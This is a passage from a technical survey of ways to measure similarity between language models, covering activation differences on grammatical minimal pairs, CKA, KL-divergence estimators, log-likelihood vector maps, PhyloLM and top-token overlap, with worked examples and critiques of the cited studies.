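| 2. These casseroles disgust/disgusts Kayla | (2, 1) | 1 | (1, 2, 0) | 1 |
| 3. Rachelle had bought that chair/chairs | (0, 1) | 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 4 |
| 4. Many girls insulted themselves/herself | (−1, 2) | 3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 |

In model $A$, pair 4 has a cosine of 0.89 with pair 3, 0 with pair 2 and −0.45 with pair 1, so its nearest neighbour is pair 3. In model $B$, the cosines are 0.58 with pair 3, 0.77 with pair 2 and 0.82 with pair 1, so its nearest neighbour is pair 1. The other three pairs have the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap is 3/4.

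That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each pair has only three possible neighbours, so two unrelated models would match on one pair in three by chance. In general, the overlap expected by chance is $k/(n-1)$.

### 104 models and 150,000 pairs

Zhou and colleagues ran the method on 104 public models with 14 million to 20 billion parameters. The set includes many base models together with their chat versions. The minimal pairs come from three existing collections.

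*BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), divides English grammar into 67 contrasts, called paradigms. Each paradigm has a sentence template, which a script filled 1,000 times from a vocabulary of a little over 3,000 items. *SLING* (2022) covers Chinese. Its pairs start from structures in a treebank, a corpus in which linguists have marked the grammar of each sentence, and hand-written rules turn these structures into correct and incorrect versions. *RuBLiMP* (2024) covers Russian and starts from sentences in open text corpora. Rules written by experts introduce the errors, and 20 native speakers with a background in linguistics checked the results.

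Each model read each sentence without any prompt. The researchers recorded activations at the third-to-last token in five evenly spaced layers, such as layers 5, 11, 16, 22 and 27 of Llama-2-7b. They chose this token because the model has read nearly the whole sentence by then, and the last tokens may only mark the end of the text. They kept one cosine for each combination of two minimal pairs, so that number must combine all five layers, though the paper does not explain how. If the layers are joined end to end, those with the largest activation differences affect the cosine most.

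To compare the models, they drew a random 10% of each collection and set $k$ to 1% of the sample size. The averages below are over all 5,356 pairs of the 104 models.

| | BLiMP (English) | SLING (Chinese) | RuBLiMP (Russian) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paradigms of 1,000 pairs | 67 | 38 | 45 |
| Pairs in the sample ($n$) | 6,700 | 3,800 | 4,500 |
| Neighbours per list ($k$) | 67 | 38 | 45 |
| Mean neighbour overlap | 0.471 | 0.414 | 0.139 |
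| Expected by chance, $k/(n-1)$ | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

For a typical English pair, about 32 of its 67 nearest neighbours in one model are also among its 67 nearest in another. Unrelated lists would share less than one neighbour on average. Even the Russian score, about six shared neighbours out of 45, is around 14 times the chance level.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the order of the three languages to training data, since English dominates most training corpora. On the Chinese pairs, the models also fall into two clusters, largely by training language. But the collections differ in more than language. Real Russian sentences presumably vary more in length, wording and structure than a thousand English sentences made from one template, and that variation alone could make the Russian neighbour lists less stable.

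### Which pairs end up as neighbours

Linguists sort the paradigms into a hierarchy. "Binding", for example, covers several paradigms about which noun a pronoun can refer to and belongs to a broader field on the border of syntax and semantics. Zhou and colleagues averaged the cosines over all 104 models and compared the averages for pairs within each class with those for pairs from different classes. They used only English and Chinese because the models agreed too little on the Russian pairs.

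At the finest level of the hierarchy, the activation differences of two pairs from the same paradigm have much higher cosine similarity than those of two pairs from different paradigms. This gap roughly halves at the next level up and again at the broadest level, where the similarity matrix no longer shows clear clusters. Some paradigms are also strongly similar to paradigms in other categories. For example, one of the binding paradigms resembles the morphology paradigms on agreement between a reflexive pronoun ("herself" or "itself") and its noun.

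The fine-grained match is weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than it looks, at least for English. Pairs from one BLiMP paradigm share a template, and *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises these templates for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. If a model's activations reflected only the template and the swapped words, its activation differences would still have high cosine similarity within a paradigm.

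Activation differences for the same grammatical category are only slightly similar across languages. Zhou and colleagues compared three English categories with their Chinese counterparts in Llama-3.1-8B, a multilingual model. Each English category was closest to the matching Chinese one, but the highest average cosine was 0.049, and for words like "any" and "ever" the matching category scored 0.01783, against 0.01780 for the next closest.

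The researchers also tested whether pairs with similar meanings have similar activation differences. They used a separate model to turn the grammatical sentence of each pair into a vector, and measured similarity of meaning as the cosine between two such vectors. It correlated only weakly with linguistic similarity. For example, the pairs "Stephanie imagined that Omar respected her/herself" and "Beth thinks that Ronald hates her/herself" had a linguistic similarity above 0.6 but a similarity of meaning below 0.3. Sentences about similar things can also have very different activation differences. The correlation might be even weaker in the full collections, because the researchers sampled equally from every band of linguistic similarity, which gives the rare high and low values extra weight.

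### Does subtraction isolate the grammar?

Zhou and colleagues assume that "the resulting difference only contains information about that phenomenon". An earlier paper that also ran minimal pairs through language models, *Decoding Probing* (2024), was more careful and attributed the activations to "whatever distinguishes these stimuli". The careful version is easier to defend. Suppose an activation were a plain sum of a part $c$ for the rest of the sentence, a part $w$ for the word that changes, and a part $r$ for how the two fit together, including any error. Then

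$$\Delta z = (c + w^+ + r^+) - (c + w^- + r^-) = (w^+ - w^-) + (r^+ - r^-)$$

The difference removes what depends only on the context $c$, but keeps the identity of the changed word and anything that depends jointly on the word and its context.

Shared vocabulary is the clearest example of how similarity can be high for reasons other than grammar. "Anne hasn't respected herself/itself" and "Dana hasn't respected herself/itself" have a high linguistic similarity, as they should, since they contain the same error. But they also swap the same two words, so $w^+-w^-$ is the same in both, and the cosine between their activation differences would be high even in a model insensitive to grammar. Conversely, different vocabulary can lower the similarity between pairs with the same error. In BLiMP's "Rose wasn't disturbing Mark" and "Rose wasn't boasting Mark", the activation difference reflects the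 error along with all the other differences between the two verbs.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a truly minimal pair is an ideal, because sentences with different words almost always convey at least slightly different messages. They measured how far real pairs fall short of this ideal by the distance between the two sentences' embeddings. Across truly minimal pairs, the probability of the message should affect both sentences alike, so their log-probabilities should be correlated. In both BLiMP and SLING, this correlation was strong but generally fell as the distance within pairs grew. This evidence concerns probabilities, not activations, but Zhou and colleagues compute activation differences on the same pairs.

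The token position also matters. Because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, a model's activations for two sentences are identical before the first word that differs. In "Rachelle had bought that chair/chairs." the third-from-last token is the noun if the tokenizer adds one end marker after the full stop. If it adds none, the third-from-last token is "that", where the activation difference is zero and so has no direction. The paper does not say how it treated such tokenizers. A change of word order causes a different problem. For "Which bikes is John fixing?" and "Which is John fixing bikes?", the difference is between the activation at "fixing" and the activation at "bikes".

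In *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, Li and Kim (2026) controlled for both problems in a related experiment. They subtracted each token's average activation from every activation of that token, to remove the word's identity. They measured activations just before the word where the sentence goes wrong, at that word, and at the final punctuation mark. They then used the difference between the average activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences as a direction that should separate the two. If a sample contains both halves of every minimal pair, this direction is the average of the activation differences.

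Just before the critical word, the direction detected nothing beyond noise, as expected. At the critical word and at the end of the sentence it worked in all 25 models, though in the smallest only for a few paradigms. It also worked across kinds of error. Leaving out all tests on the kind of error that had supplied the direction lowered the success rate at the final token by only about 2% on average. Activation differences therefore seem to have a component that marks a sentence as ungrammatical whatever the error. This is compatible with the weak clustering by broad category that Zhou and colleagues found, since a small common component can show up in an average over 1,600 sentences and still add little to the cosine between the differences for two individual pairs.

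Some of the signal has little to do with grammar. A direction from one paradigm worked better on another when the two had similar sentence lengths and overlapping vocabulary, though directions still worked after correcting for these similarities. Grammaticality directions also succeeded in about 11% of Li and Kim's tests on contrasts such as plausible versus implausible events, compared with 56% on other grammatical contrasts.

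Some pairs are flawed. Warstadt and colleagues had 20 people judge five pairs from each paradigm, and the majority agreed with the intended answer on 96.4% of them, but this check covered only 335 of the 67,000 pairs. Zhou and colleagues give "There continued to be a popsicle scaring Frank" as an example of an ungrammatical sentence. It is strange but grammatical, with the same construction as "There continued to be problems".

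Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the collections may break their assumption. This is a serious problem for conclusions about grammar. It is less serious for comparing models, because all the models are given the same pairs, flaws included, and an overlap of 0.471 reflects a real similarity, though not necessarily in grammar. But the flaws can raise the overlap. If two models both respond mainly to the swap of "herself" for "itself", they will produce similar neighbour lists even if they have no grammar in common.

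### Other ways to compare activations

Neighbour overlap can also be measured without minimal pairs. Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, applied it to raw activations for 2,048 web texts and 24 models of various sizes. For a text about ice climbing, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. Many of the neighbours ended by inviting the reader to follow somebody on Twitter. Layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma shared six of ten, but these were entirely different texts from those at Llama's layer 10.

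Across all the models, the overlap was highest between layers at the same relative depth. This supports Zhou and colleagues' choice of evenly spaced layers, which sit at similar relative depths in a 7-layer model and a 49-layer one. The Twitter example also illustrates why activations are subtracted. Two models' raw activations can be similar because both reflect topic, style and formatting. These are nearly constant within a minimal pair, so subtraction mostly removes them, and overlap between the differences shows a narrower kind of similarity.

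The other common score is centred kernel alignment, or CKA. For each model one makes a table $K$ of the inner products between the activations for every two inputs, and centres it so that each row and column sums to zero. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns, whatever the widths of the models, and CKA is the cosine between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{ij}\bar K^A_{ij}\,\bar K^B_{ij}}{\|\bar K^A\|\,\|\bar K^B\|}$$

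Here $\bar K$ is a centred table and $\|\bar K\|$ is its length when written out as a vector. CKA uses all the distances between inputs, while neighbour overlap uses only which inputs appear in each $k$-item list. Either score can take raw activations or activation differences as input.

A third procedure sounds similar but answers a different question. To see what fine-tuning changed, one can give a base model and its fine-tuned version the same text and subtract one activation from the other:

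$$\delta(x) = z^{\text{tuned}}(x) - z^{\text{base}}(x)$$

This method subtracts one model's activations from another's, whereas Zhou and colleagues subtract the activations for one sentence from those for another. Subtracting across models requires two models of equal width whose activation entries still correspond, which in practice means that one model is derived from the other.

### What neighbour overlap and CKA certify

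A high nearest-neighbour overlap does not guarantee a high CKA, or vice versa. Suppose each activation is a single number. Model $A$ maps six inputs to 0, 1, 10, 11, 20 and 21, and model $B$ maps the same inputs, in the same order, to 0, 1, 20, 21, 10 and 11. Every input has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so the overlap with $k=1$ is perfect, but CKA (here the squared correlation) is only 0.25.

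Suppose there are two groups of four inputs, 1,000 units apart. Within each group, the inputs are at 0, 1, 5 and 6 in model $A$, and the middle two are swapped in model $B$. Every input's nearest neighbour changes, so the nearest-neighbour overlap is 0, but CKA is above 0.9999 because it depends mostly on the large gap between the groups.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use such observations to order measures by strictness. If two models agree exactly on all distances, up to a common scale, they must agree on every neighbour list. The reverse does not hold, because stretching the distances without changing their order does not change the lists but can lower CKA. As the second example shows, CKA guarantees matching neighbour lists only when the score is exactly 1.

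The two scores also have different chance levels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that neighbour overlap between unrelated activations averages $k/(n-1)$ regardless of the models' widths, while the chance level of CKA rises with width. Shi and colleagues express CKA's chance level in terms of the number of directions in which a model's activations effectively vary. With 6,700 inputs, the expected CKA between two unrelated models is 0.015 if each uses 100 directions and 0.15 if each uses 1,000. For a set of models as mixed as the one Zhou and colleagues tested, raw CKA would have been biased towards the wide ones.

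To correct for chance, Gröger and colleagues match each input in one model with a random input in the other, recompute the score many times, and count only the amount by which the real score exceeds nearly all the shuffled scores. They applied this correction to an influential claim that vision and language models grow more alike as they become more capable. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models come to share local neighbourhoods but found little evidence of a shared global geometry.

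Shi and colleagues dispute the second half. Gröger and colleagues took the highest CKA over all pairs of layers before correcting it, so the correction depends on the layers with the highest chance level. In the first LLaMA family, this turned an upward trend with size (0.68) into a downward one (−0.85). At a fixed middle or last layer, the corrected trend kept its original sign in all four families they tested. Two of the families had only three sizes, too few for a significant trend, so global similarity remains an open question. This does not affect the scores of Zhou and colleagues, because they come from neighbour overlap and from layers fixed in advance.

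Overlap measured on a small collection may reflect only coarse agreement. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the nearest neighbour in a small collection may not be very near, so two models can agree for lack of alternatives. With $k=10$, the overlap between an image model and a language model fell from 0.135 on 1,024 items to 0.008 on 15 million. It held steady only when $k$ grew with the collection, at 1% of its size. Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement on coarse categories alone. Shi and colleagues found almost no decline between models of the same kind, Pythia-410M models with different seeds, as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 items.

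Zhou and colleagues also set $k$ at 1%, and their pairs are grouped into categories. Gröger and colleagues warn that their guarantees fail for grouped inputs unless the shuffling stays within the groups. The English sample has about 100 pairs from each paradigm. If two models both placed every pair closest to the rest of its own paradigm, but in a random order, each list would hold 67 of the same 99 candidates, and the expected overlap would be 67/99, or 0.68. If only 83% of each list came from the right paradigm and everything else were random, the overlap would be about 0.47, which is what Zhou and colleagues measured. The English score is far above chance, but it does not show that models agree on anything finer than which paradigm a pair came from.

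The same calculation gives 0.38 for Chinese and 0.45 for Russian. The measured Chinese score, 0.414, is higher than two models would reach by sorting pairs perfectly by paradigm, so at least some of the models must also agree on details within a paradigm. The benchmark differs between languages because $k$ is tied to the size of the sample. English has the most paradigms, so its lists are the longest and include the largest share of each paradigm, which raises the overlap even if the sorting is no better. Relative to this benchmark, the Chinese score is the highest of the three, and English's lead in the raw scores may come partly from the choice of $k$.

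## Divergence of output distributions

Outputs have fixed meanings, so one can directly compare the probabilities from two models with the same tokenizer, without using neighbour lists. The remaining problem is how to combine thousands of these comparisons into a single score.

### KL divergence for one token

The usual score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions $p$ and $q$ over the next token $v$ it is

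$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The logarithm measures how much more probable the token is under $p$ than under $q$, and the factor $p(v)$ weights each token by how often $p$ would produce it. Suppose that only "are", "were" and "is" can follow "The keys to the cabinet". Model $p$ gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and model $q$ gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms,

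$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=0.7\ln\tfrac{0.7}{0.5}+0.2\ln\tfrac{0.2}{0.3}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.2}\approx 0.085$$

This result is in nats, and dividing by $\ln 2$ gives about 0.12 bits. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q,p)$, is about 0.092 nats. The two differ because each weights the tokens by a different model's probabilities.

In data compression, $\mathrm{KL}(p,q)$ is the average extra length per token when text from $p$ is encoded with a code designed for $q$. Such a code gives short codewords to the tokens that $q$ makes probable, so some codewords are the wrong length for text from $p$. The divergence is zero only if the distributions are identical, and it has no upper limit. If $q$ gave "is" a probability of zero, the divergence would be infinite.

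### Why nobody can compute it for whole texts

For whole texts the formula is the same, but the sum runs over every text the models could write. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ texts of exactly 20 tokens, and there is no fixed limit on length. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) cites a proof that computing the divergence is hard even for some far simpler language models.

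The standard substitute is to sample texts from model $p$ and average $\log p(x)/q(x)$ over them. This average converges to the true divergence as the number of texts grows, but it varies a lot from sample to sample and can even be negative, which the true divergence never is. In the example above, the log-ratio is 0.34 for "are", −0.41 for "were" and −0.69 for "is", so an estimate from a single draw is negative 30% of the time.

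A common remedy adds $q(x)/p(x)-1$ to each term, which averages zero and keeps every term from going negative. The three values in the example become 0.05, 0.09 and 0.31, and their average weighted by $p$ is still 0.085. However, $q(x)/p(x)$ can be very large when $q$ gives a text much more probability than $p$ does, and Amini and colleagues found that the variance of this estimator can grow without bound.

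Their own estimator uses more of what the models compute. The divergence between whole texts breaks down into next-token divergences:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t}),\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

Here $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}$ is the average over texts sampled from $p$. At each step both models give a probability for every token in the vocabulary, so one can calculate the next-token divergence exactly instead of estimating it from the one token sampled from $p$. The resulting estimate is still correct on average, and its variance is never higher than that of plain sampling.

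Divergence between output distributions is a good way to compare two models with the same vocabulary, such as a model before and after fine-tuning. It is less practical for large collections, because every model has to generate texts that all the others then score, and a thousand models form about half a million pairs.

### Log-likelihood vectors

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* avoids this computation by having all models score the same fixed texts. The log-likelihood $\ell_i(x)=\log p_i(x)$ is the logarithm of the probability that model $i$ gives to text $x$, and a model's log-likelihood vector lists these values for all $N$ texts. Each model needs to process the texts only once. For a model with seven billion parameters, processing 10,000 texts took about ten minutes on one graphics processor.

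The method then estimates the divergence between any two models from their vectors:

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx \operatorname{Var}_{x\sim p_0}\big(\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)\big)$$

where $p_0$ is the unknown source of the texts. This looks odd at first. By definition, KL divergence is the *mean* of the log-likelihood difference over texts that model $i$ writes, whereas the formula takes a *variance* over texts that neither model wrote.

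A short calculation explains the change. Write $d(x)=\ell_i(x)-\ell_j(x)$, so that $p_j(x)=p_i(x)\,e^{-d(x)}$. The probabilities under $p_j$ must sum to one, which means that

$$1=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_i}\big[e^{-d}\big]\approx 1-\mathbb{E}[d]+\tfrac12\mathbb{E}[d^2]$$

The mean $\mathbb{E}[d]$ is the KL divergence, so it is about half of $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$. If the differences are small, $\mathbb{E}[d]^2$ is negligible and $\mathbb{E}[d^2]$ is nearly equal to the variance. If model $i$ is also close to $p_0$, the variance hardly changes when the texts come from $p_0$ instead. The published proof places all the models in a single exponential family (a standard type of statistical model) centred on $p_0$, and expands the logarithm of the normalising constant to second order.

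In the three-token example, half the variance of the log-ratio is 0.076 if the tokens are drawn from $p$ and 0.097 if they are drawn from $q$. The exact divergences are 0.085 and 0.092, so the approximation is decent even though the two distributions are not especially close.

The mean difference over the fixed texts shows which model predicts them better. It would not work as a measure of distance, because two equally good models with opposite strengths would have a mean difference of zero.

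### Four texts and double centring

The table gives invented log-likelihoods, in nats, for two models and four texts.

| Text | Model A | Model B | Difference | A, double-centred | B, double-centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −98 | −100 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −150 | −154 | 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | −121 | −120 | −1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | −77 | −80 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The mean difference is 2, and the four differences deviate from it by 0, 2, −3 and 1. Their variance is $(0+4+9+1)/4=3.5$, so the estimated KL divergence is half of that, about 1.75 nats per text.

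Double centring turns this calculation into a distance between points. First one subtracts each model's own average from its log-likelihoods (−111.5 for A and −113.5 for B). Then one subtracts, for each text, the average of what remains over all models. If $q_i$ is the resulting vector for model $i$,

$$2\,\mathrm{KL}(p_i,p_j)\approx \frac{\|q_i-q_j\|^2}{N}$$

In the table, the squared distance between the last two columns is 14, and $14/4$ is again 3.5. If we did not subtract each model's average, the squared distance would be 30, because it would include A's average lead of 2 nats per text. This subtraction also removes some errors, such as a bug that lowers all of one model's log-likelihoods by the same amount. Subtracting each text's average puts the average model at the origin and leaves all distances unchanged.

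### How far to trust the approximation

The proof assumes that both models are close to the source of the texts, so that log-likelihood differences are small, but these differences are not small for real models. The published estimate for Llama-3-8B and a fine-tuned version of it, Hermes-2-Theta, is 222 nats per text. This corresponds to log-likelihood differences with a standard deviation of about 21 nats, far outside the range where the expansion above is accurate.

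Half the variance of the difference in log-probability between two models can approximate their KL divergence even when the differences are large. The difference for a text is the sum of the differences for its tokens. If the token differences are many, small and nearly independent, their sum roughly follows a normal distribution. For an exactly normal distribution, the KL divergence is exactly half the variance, however large the variance is.

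The approximation is less reliable when a difference persists throughout a text. Suppose model A needs 0.1 fewer bits per byte than model B to encode computer code, B has the same advantage on prose, and half the texts are of each kind. For texts of 972 bytes, the average length in the study, the log-likelihood difference is then about +67 nats on code and −67 on prose. The estimate, half the variance, is about 2,270 nats per text, or 3.4 bits per byte. If the texts were half as long, it would be 1.7 bits per byte. The true divergence per byte should not depend so strongly on text length, so the estimate probably exaggerates the distance between models with different specialities.

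*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* first compares Llama-2-7b with its chat version. The two share a tokenizer, so their next-token divergences can be computed exactly. Across texts, the sum of these divergences had a correlation of 0.893 with an estimate from the log-probabilities of each text's individual tokens. The paper then compares this token-level estimate with the distance between log-likelihood vectors for every pair among 287 models with the same tokenizer, and finds a correlation of 0.904.

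The second result compares one approximation with another, and the paper acknowledges that the token-level version tends to overestimate KL divergence. A correlation also does not show whether the estimates are the right size, since it would be just as high if every estimate were ten times too large. The checks support using the distances to judge which models are closer together, but they do not establish the absolute values.

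### A map of 1,018 models

The collection consists of 1,000 frequently downloaded models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and 18 models from DeepSeek. Each model scored 10,000 passages of up to 1,024 bytes from the Pile, which some of the models had been trained on. The passages fall into 17 categories, including 2,353 from web pages, 1,763 from biomedical papers, 925 from code on GitHub and 22 from the emails of the energy company Enron.

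The map is drawn with t-SNE, a method that arranges points on a page so that close neighbours stay together. Models of the same family form clusters, and models specialised in programming occupy a fairly compact region of their own. The published map uses the vectors before centring, so a model's position also reflects how well it predicts the texts on average.

Lists of nearest neighbours are easier to interpret than the picture. The closest model to Llama-3-8B is a re-upload under another name, at practically zero distance, and eight of its other nine nearest neighbours also have "Llama-3" or "Llama3" in their names. The nearest neighbour of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter base model is a 16-billion-parameter base model from the same company, rather than its own chat version. Some models have no close neighbours. CodeGemma-2b, for example, is about seven times as far from its nearest neighbour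 as Llama-3-8B is from its tenth nearest.

Although each vector has 10,000 entries, 82 directions account for 95% of the variation between models. A linear model given only the centred vectors predicted the average score on six benchmarks with a correlation of 0.976. That figure is probably too high, because close relatives of a test model could appear among the models used to fit the predictor.

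### A scale in bits per byte

The divergence between two models' distributions over whole texts normally grows with the length of the texts. Dividing it by the number of bytes allows a fair comparison between models with different tokenizers, which can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. For texts averaging 972 bytes, 1,000 nats per text is 1.484 bits per byte.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2026) uses this unit and the same 10,000 texts to measure how much various changes shift a model's output distribution. The table includes quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory.

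| What differs | Models | Median, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 training steps, late in training | Pythia, five sizes | 0.011 |
| Seed | Seven 410-million-parameter Pythias | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning | 66 pairs of base and fine-tuned models | 0.40 |
| 8-bit quantization | 50 frequently downloaded models | 0.44 |
| Size | Pythia, five sizes | 0.48 |
| Random pair of the same type | Public models | 0.95 |
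| Random pair of any type | Public models | 2.2 |

The figure for size ranges from about 0.15 to 1.7. The 410-million-parameter Pythia is 0.28 from the one-billion-parameter model and 1.7 from the largest, which has 6.9 billion. Some of the other medians also come from widely spread values. The mean for fine-tuning is 1.5, almost four times the median, so a few fine-tuned models must have moved very far from their base.

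The table's rows use different models, so their order does not show that rounding a model's weights to 8 bits changes it more than retraining it from scratch with a new seed. All the seed comparisons involve one small architecture, trained on the corpus that supplied the test texts. The quantization row covers 50 popular models, many of them larger and trained on other data. A fair comparison would quantize the same Pythia models that provided the figure for seeds. The seed comparisons also leave out two of the nine seeds because of sudden jumps in the training loss, which probably makes the seeds look slightly more alike.

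Kishino and colleagues present the scale as absolute. For reference, they report that the model in their set that predicted the texts best needed about 0.71 bits per byte to encode them. Taken literally, the median for random pairs would mean that encoding one model's text with another's probabilities takes an extra 2.2 bits per byte, three times what the best model needs in total. That is hard to believe of two competent language models. According to the formula, a value of 2.2 only requires log-likelihood differences with a standard deviation of about 54 nats per text, or 0.08 bits per byte. The larger values are best treated as distances on a common scale, not literal code lengths.

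### Prompts and responses

Passages from a corpus suit base models, but people mostly use chat models to answer questions, so in 2026 Oyama and colleagues extended the method to pairs of a prompt $x$ and a response $y$. Each entry of the vector is now $\log p(y\mid x)$, the log-probability of a fixed response given its prompt. By the same argument as before, half the variance of the difference between two models' vectors approximates the KL divergence between their responses, averaged over prompts. Oyama and colleagues mapped 552 models using pairs from Tulu 3, a public set of instructions and answers.

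This study also checks the approximation more directly. Eight chat models each wrote responses to 10,000 prompts, which gave an ordinary sampling estimate of the divergence. The rank correlation between this estimate and the approximation was 0.94. In a second experiment, with 24 models and 1,000 prompts, it was 0.83. These correlations again measure agreement on the order of the distances, not their size, but this comparison does use text that the models themselves produced.

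A single model can occupy several points on the map, depending on how it is prompted. Adding "Let's think step by step" to every prompt moves all the models in a similar direction, and repeating the prompt moves them in another. Making both changes moves a model by roughly the sum of the two shifts. Any comparison of two chat models should therefore use the same prompt format for both.

The authors also tried subtracting the log-probability of the response without its prompt:

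$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y)$$

This quantity, a form of pointwise mutual information, measures how much the prompt helps the model predict the response. It sometimes reflects fine-tuning data more clearly than $\log p(y\mid x)$ does. Training a version of the small model SmolLM2 on Tulu 3 raised the quantity's average from 78 to 112 nats on Tulu 3 pairs and lowered it from 50 to 47 on pairs from another instruction set, Infinity-Instruct. But training a Qwen2 model on Infinity-Instruct raised the average on Infinity-Instruct pairs by only 0.4 nats, and the paper describes the advantage over $\log p(y\mid x)$ as inconsistent.

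### PhyloLM

Log-likelihood vectors cannot be computed for closed models that return only text. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) requires only short samples of generated text, so it could cover 45 closed models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, alongside 111 open ones.

Their method borrows a formula from population genetics. Geneticists compare two populations by how often each variant of a gene, called an allele, occurs in them. In PhyloLM a model plays the part of a population, a context (the beginning of a text) that of a gene, and the continuation that of an allele. If $P_1(a\mid g)$ is the share of model 1's samples in context $g$ that give continuation $a$, the similarity is

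$$S=\frac{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)\,P_2(a\mid g)}{\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_1(a\mid g)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g\sum_a P_2(a\mid g)^2}}$$

The similarity $S$ between two models is the cosine between their lists of output frequencies. For the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), $S$ is 0.95. The distance between the models is $-\log S$, here about 0.05. A standard algorithm converts the distances between all models into a family tree. The tree's branches matched the true ones for five models of the Mistral family whose history is known.

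The choice of context strongly affects the comparison. Every model outputs "you" after "May the force be with", so this context is useless for telling models apart. If a context is too open, two models almost never produce the same continuation. Yax and colleagues took lines from a collection of mathematical web pages and a set of programming problems, and cut each off at a random point between the 20th and 100th characters. They chose 128 contexts and sampled 32 continuations of each, for a total of 4,096 short queries per model.

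Sampling also makes models look less alike than they are. Suppose a model spread its probability evenly over 100 continuations in every context. With 32 samples per context, two runs of this model would have a similarity of only about 0.24, because most of the samples in one run would not occur in the other. For a model with three continuations in every context, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the similarity would be 0.97. Yax and colleagues saw this effect in practice when too few samples made all the models appear unrelated. A low score can therefore mean either that two models have different distributions or that both spread their probability over many continuations.

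### Overlap of the top-ranked tokens

TokenPrint, the method of Wu and colleagues, ignores the probabilities and uses only their order. Each model receives 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Bhutan is", and the method records its 20 highest-ranked next tokens for each. If $F_a(p)$ is the set of top tokens of model $a$ for prompt $p$, and $P$ is the set of prompts, the top-token overlap is

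$$S(a,b)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\frac{|F_a(p)\cap F_b(p)|}{|F_a(p)\cup F_b(p)|}$$

The Jaccard overlap between two models' sets of top tokens is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. If one model's top three tokens are "are", "were" and "is" and another's are "are", "is" and "on", they share two of four tokens, so the overlap is 0.5. With sets of 20, an overlap of 0.22 means about seven shared tokens, and 0.81 means about 18.

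The rankings come either from the final output or from applying the model's output matrix to the activation at a layer shortly before it. Tokens are compared as strings of characters, with surrounding spaces removed, so the models do not need the same tokenizer.

Some tokens, such as "the", rank highly after almost any prompt, and models with the same vocabulary share more of them. To correct for this, Wu and colleagues compare model $a$'s tokens for one prompt with model $b$'s tokens for a different, randomly chosen prompt. They average the score over 200 such mismatches and subtract the result from the raw score. The correction averages 0.089 for models with the same tokenizer and 0.054 for models with different tokenizers. Pairs of models with no documented relationship have an average raw score of 0.22, which the correction reduces to 0.17.

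The overlap measure uses only the ranking of tokens by probability, so it misses some real differences. For example, the distributions (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) over the same three tokens would count as identical. Making a model more or less confident by rescaling all its scores before the softmax changes KL divergence but not the overlap.

This may help to recognise families of models. On 26 models, top-token overlap separated pairs of the same lineage from other pairs with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.765 for a measure that uses the probabilities. Wu and colleagues present the probability-based measure as following PhyloLM, but it uses TokenPrint's prompts and sums $\sqrt{P_a P_b}$ over the exact probabilities, whereas PhyloLM takes a cosine between sampled frequencies. The result therefore does not show that TokenPrint beats PhyloLM as published.

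By top-token overlap, 8-bit quantization changes a model less than fine-tuning does, whereas the two had almost the same median on the bits-per-byte scale. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rounded to 8 bits had an overlap of 0.92 with the original, while the highest overlap between two different models in the main set was 0.81, for Qwen2.5-32B and its instruction-tuned version. Part of the reason may be that small changes in probability often leave the top 20 tokens the same but add up over a passage of a thousand bytes. Kishino and colleagues found that quantization moves the models of a family in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.98 among Llama 2 models. A consistent shift like this could produce a large variance even if each prediction barely changed. But the overlap figure for quantization comes from one model, so the contrast is only suggestive.

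### The choice of texts and tokenizers

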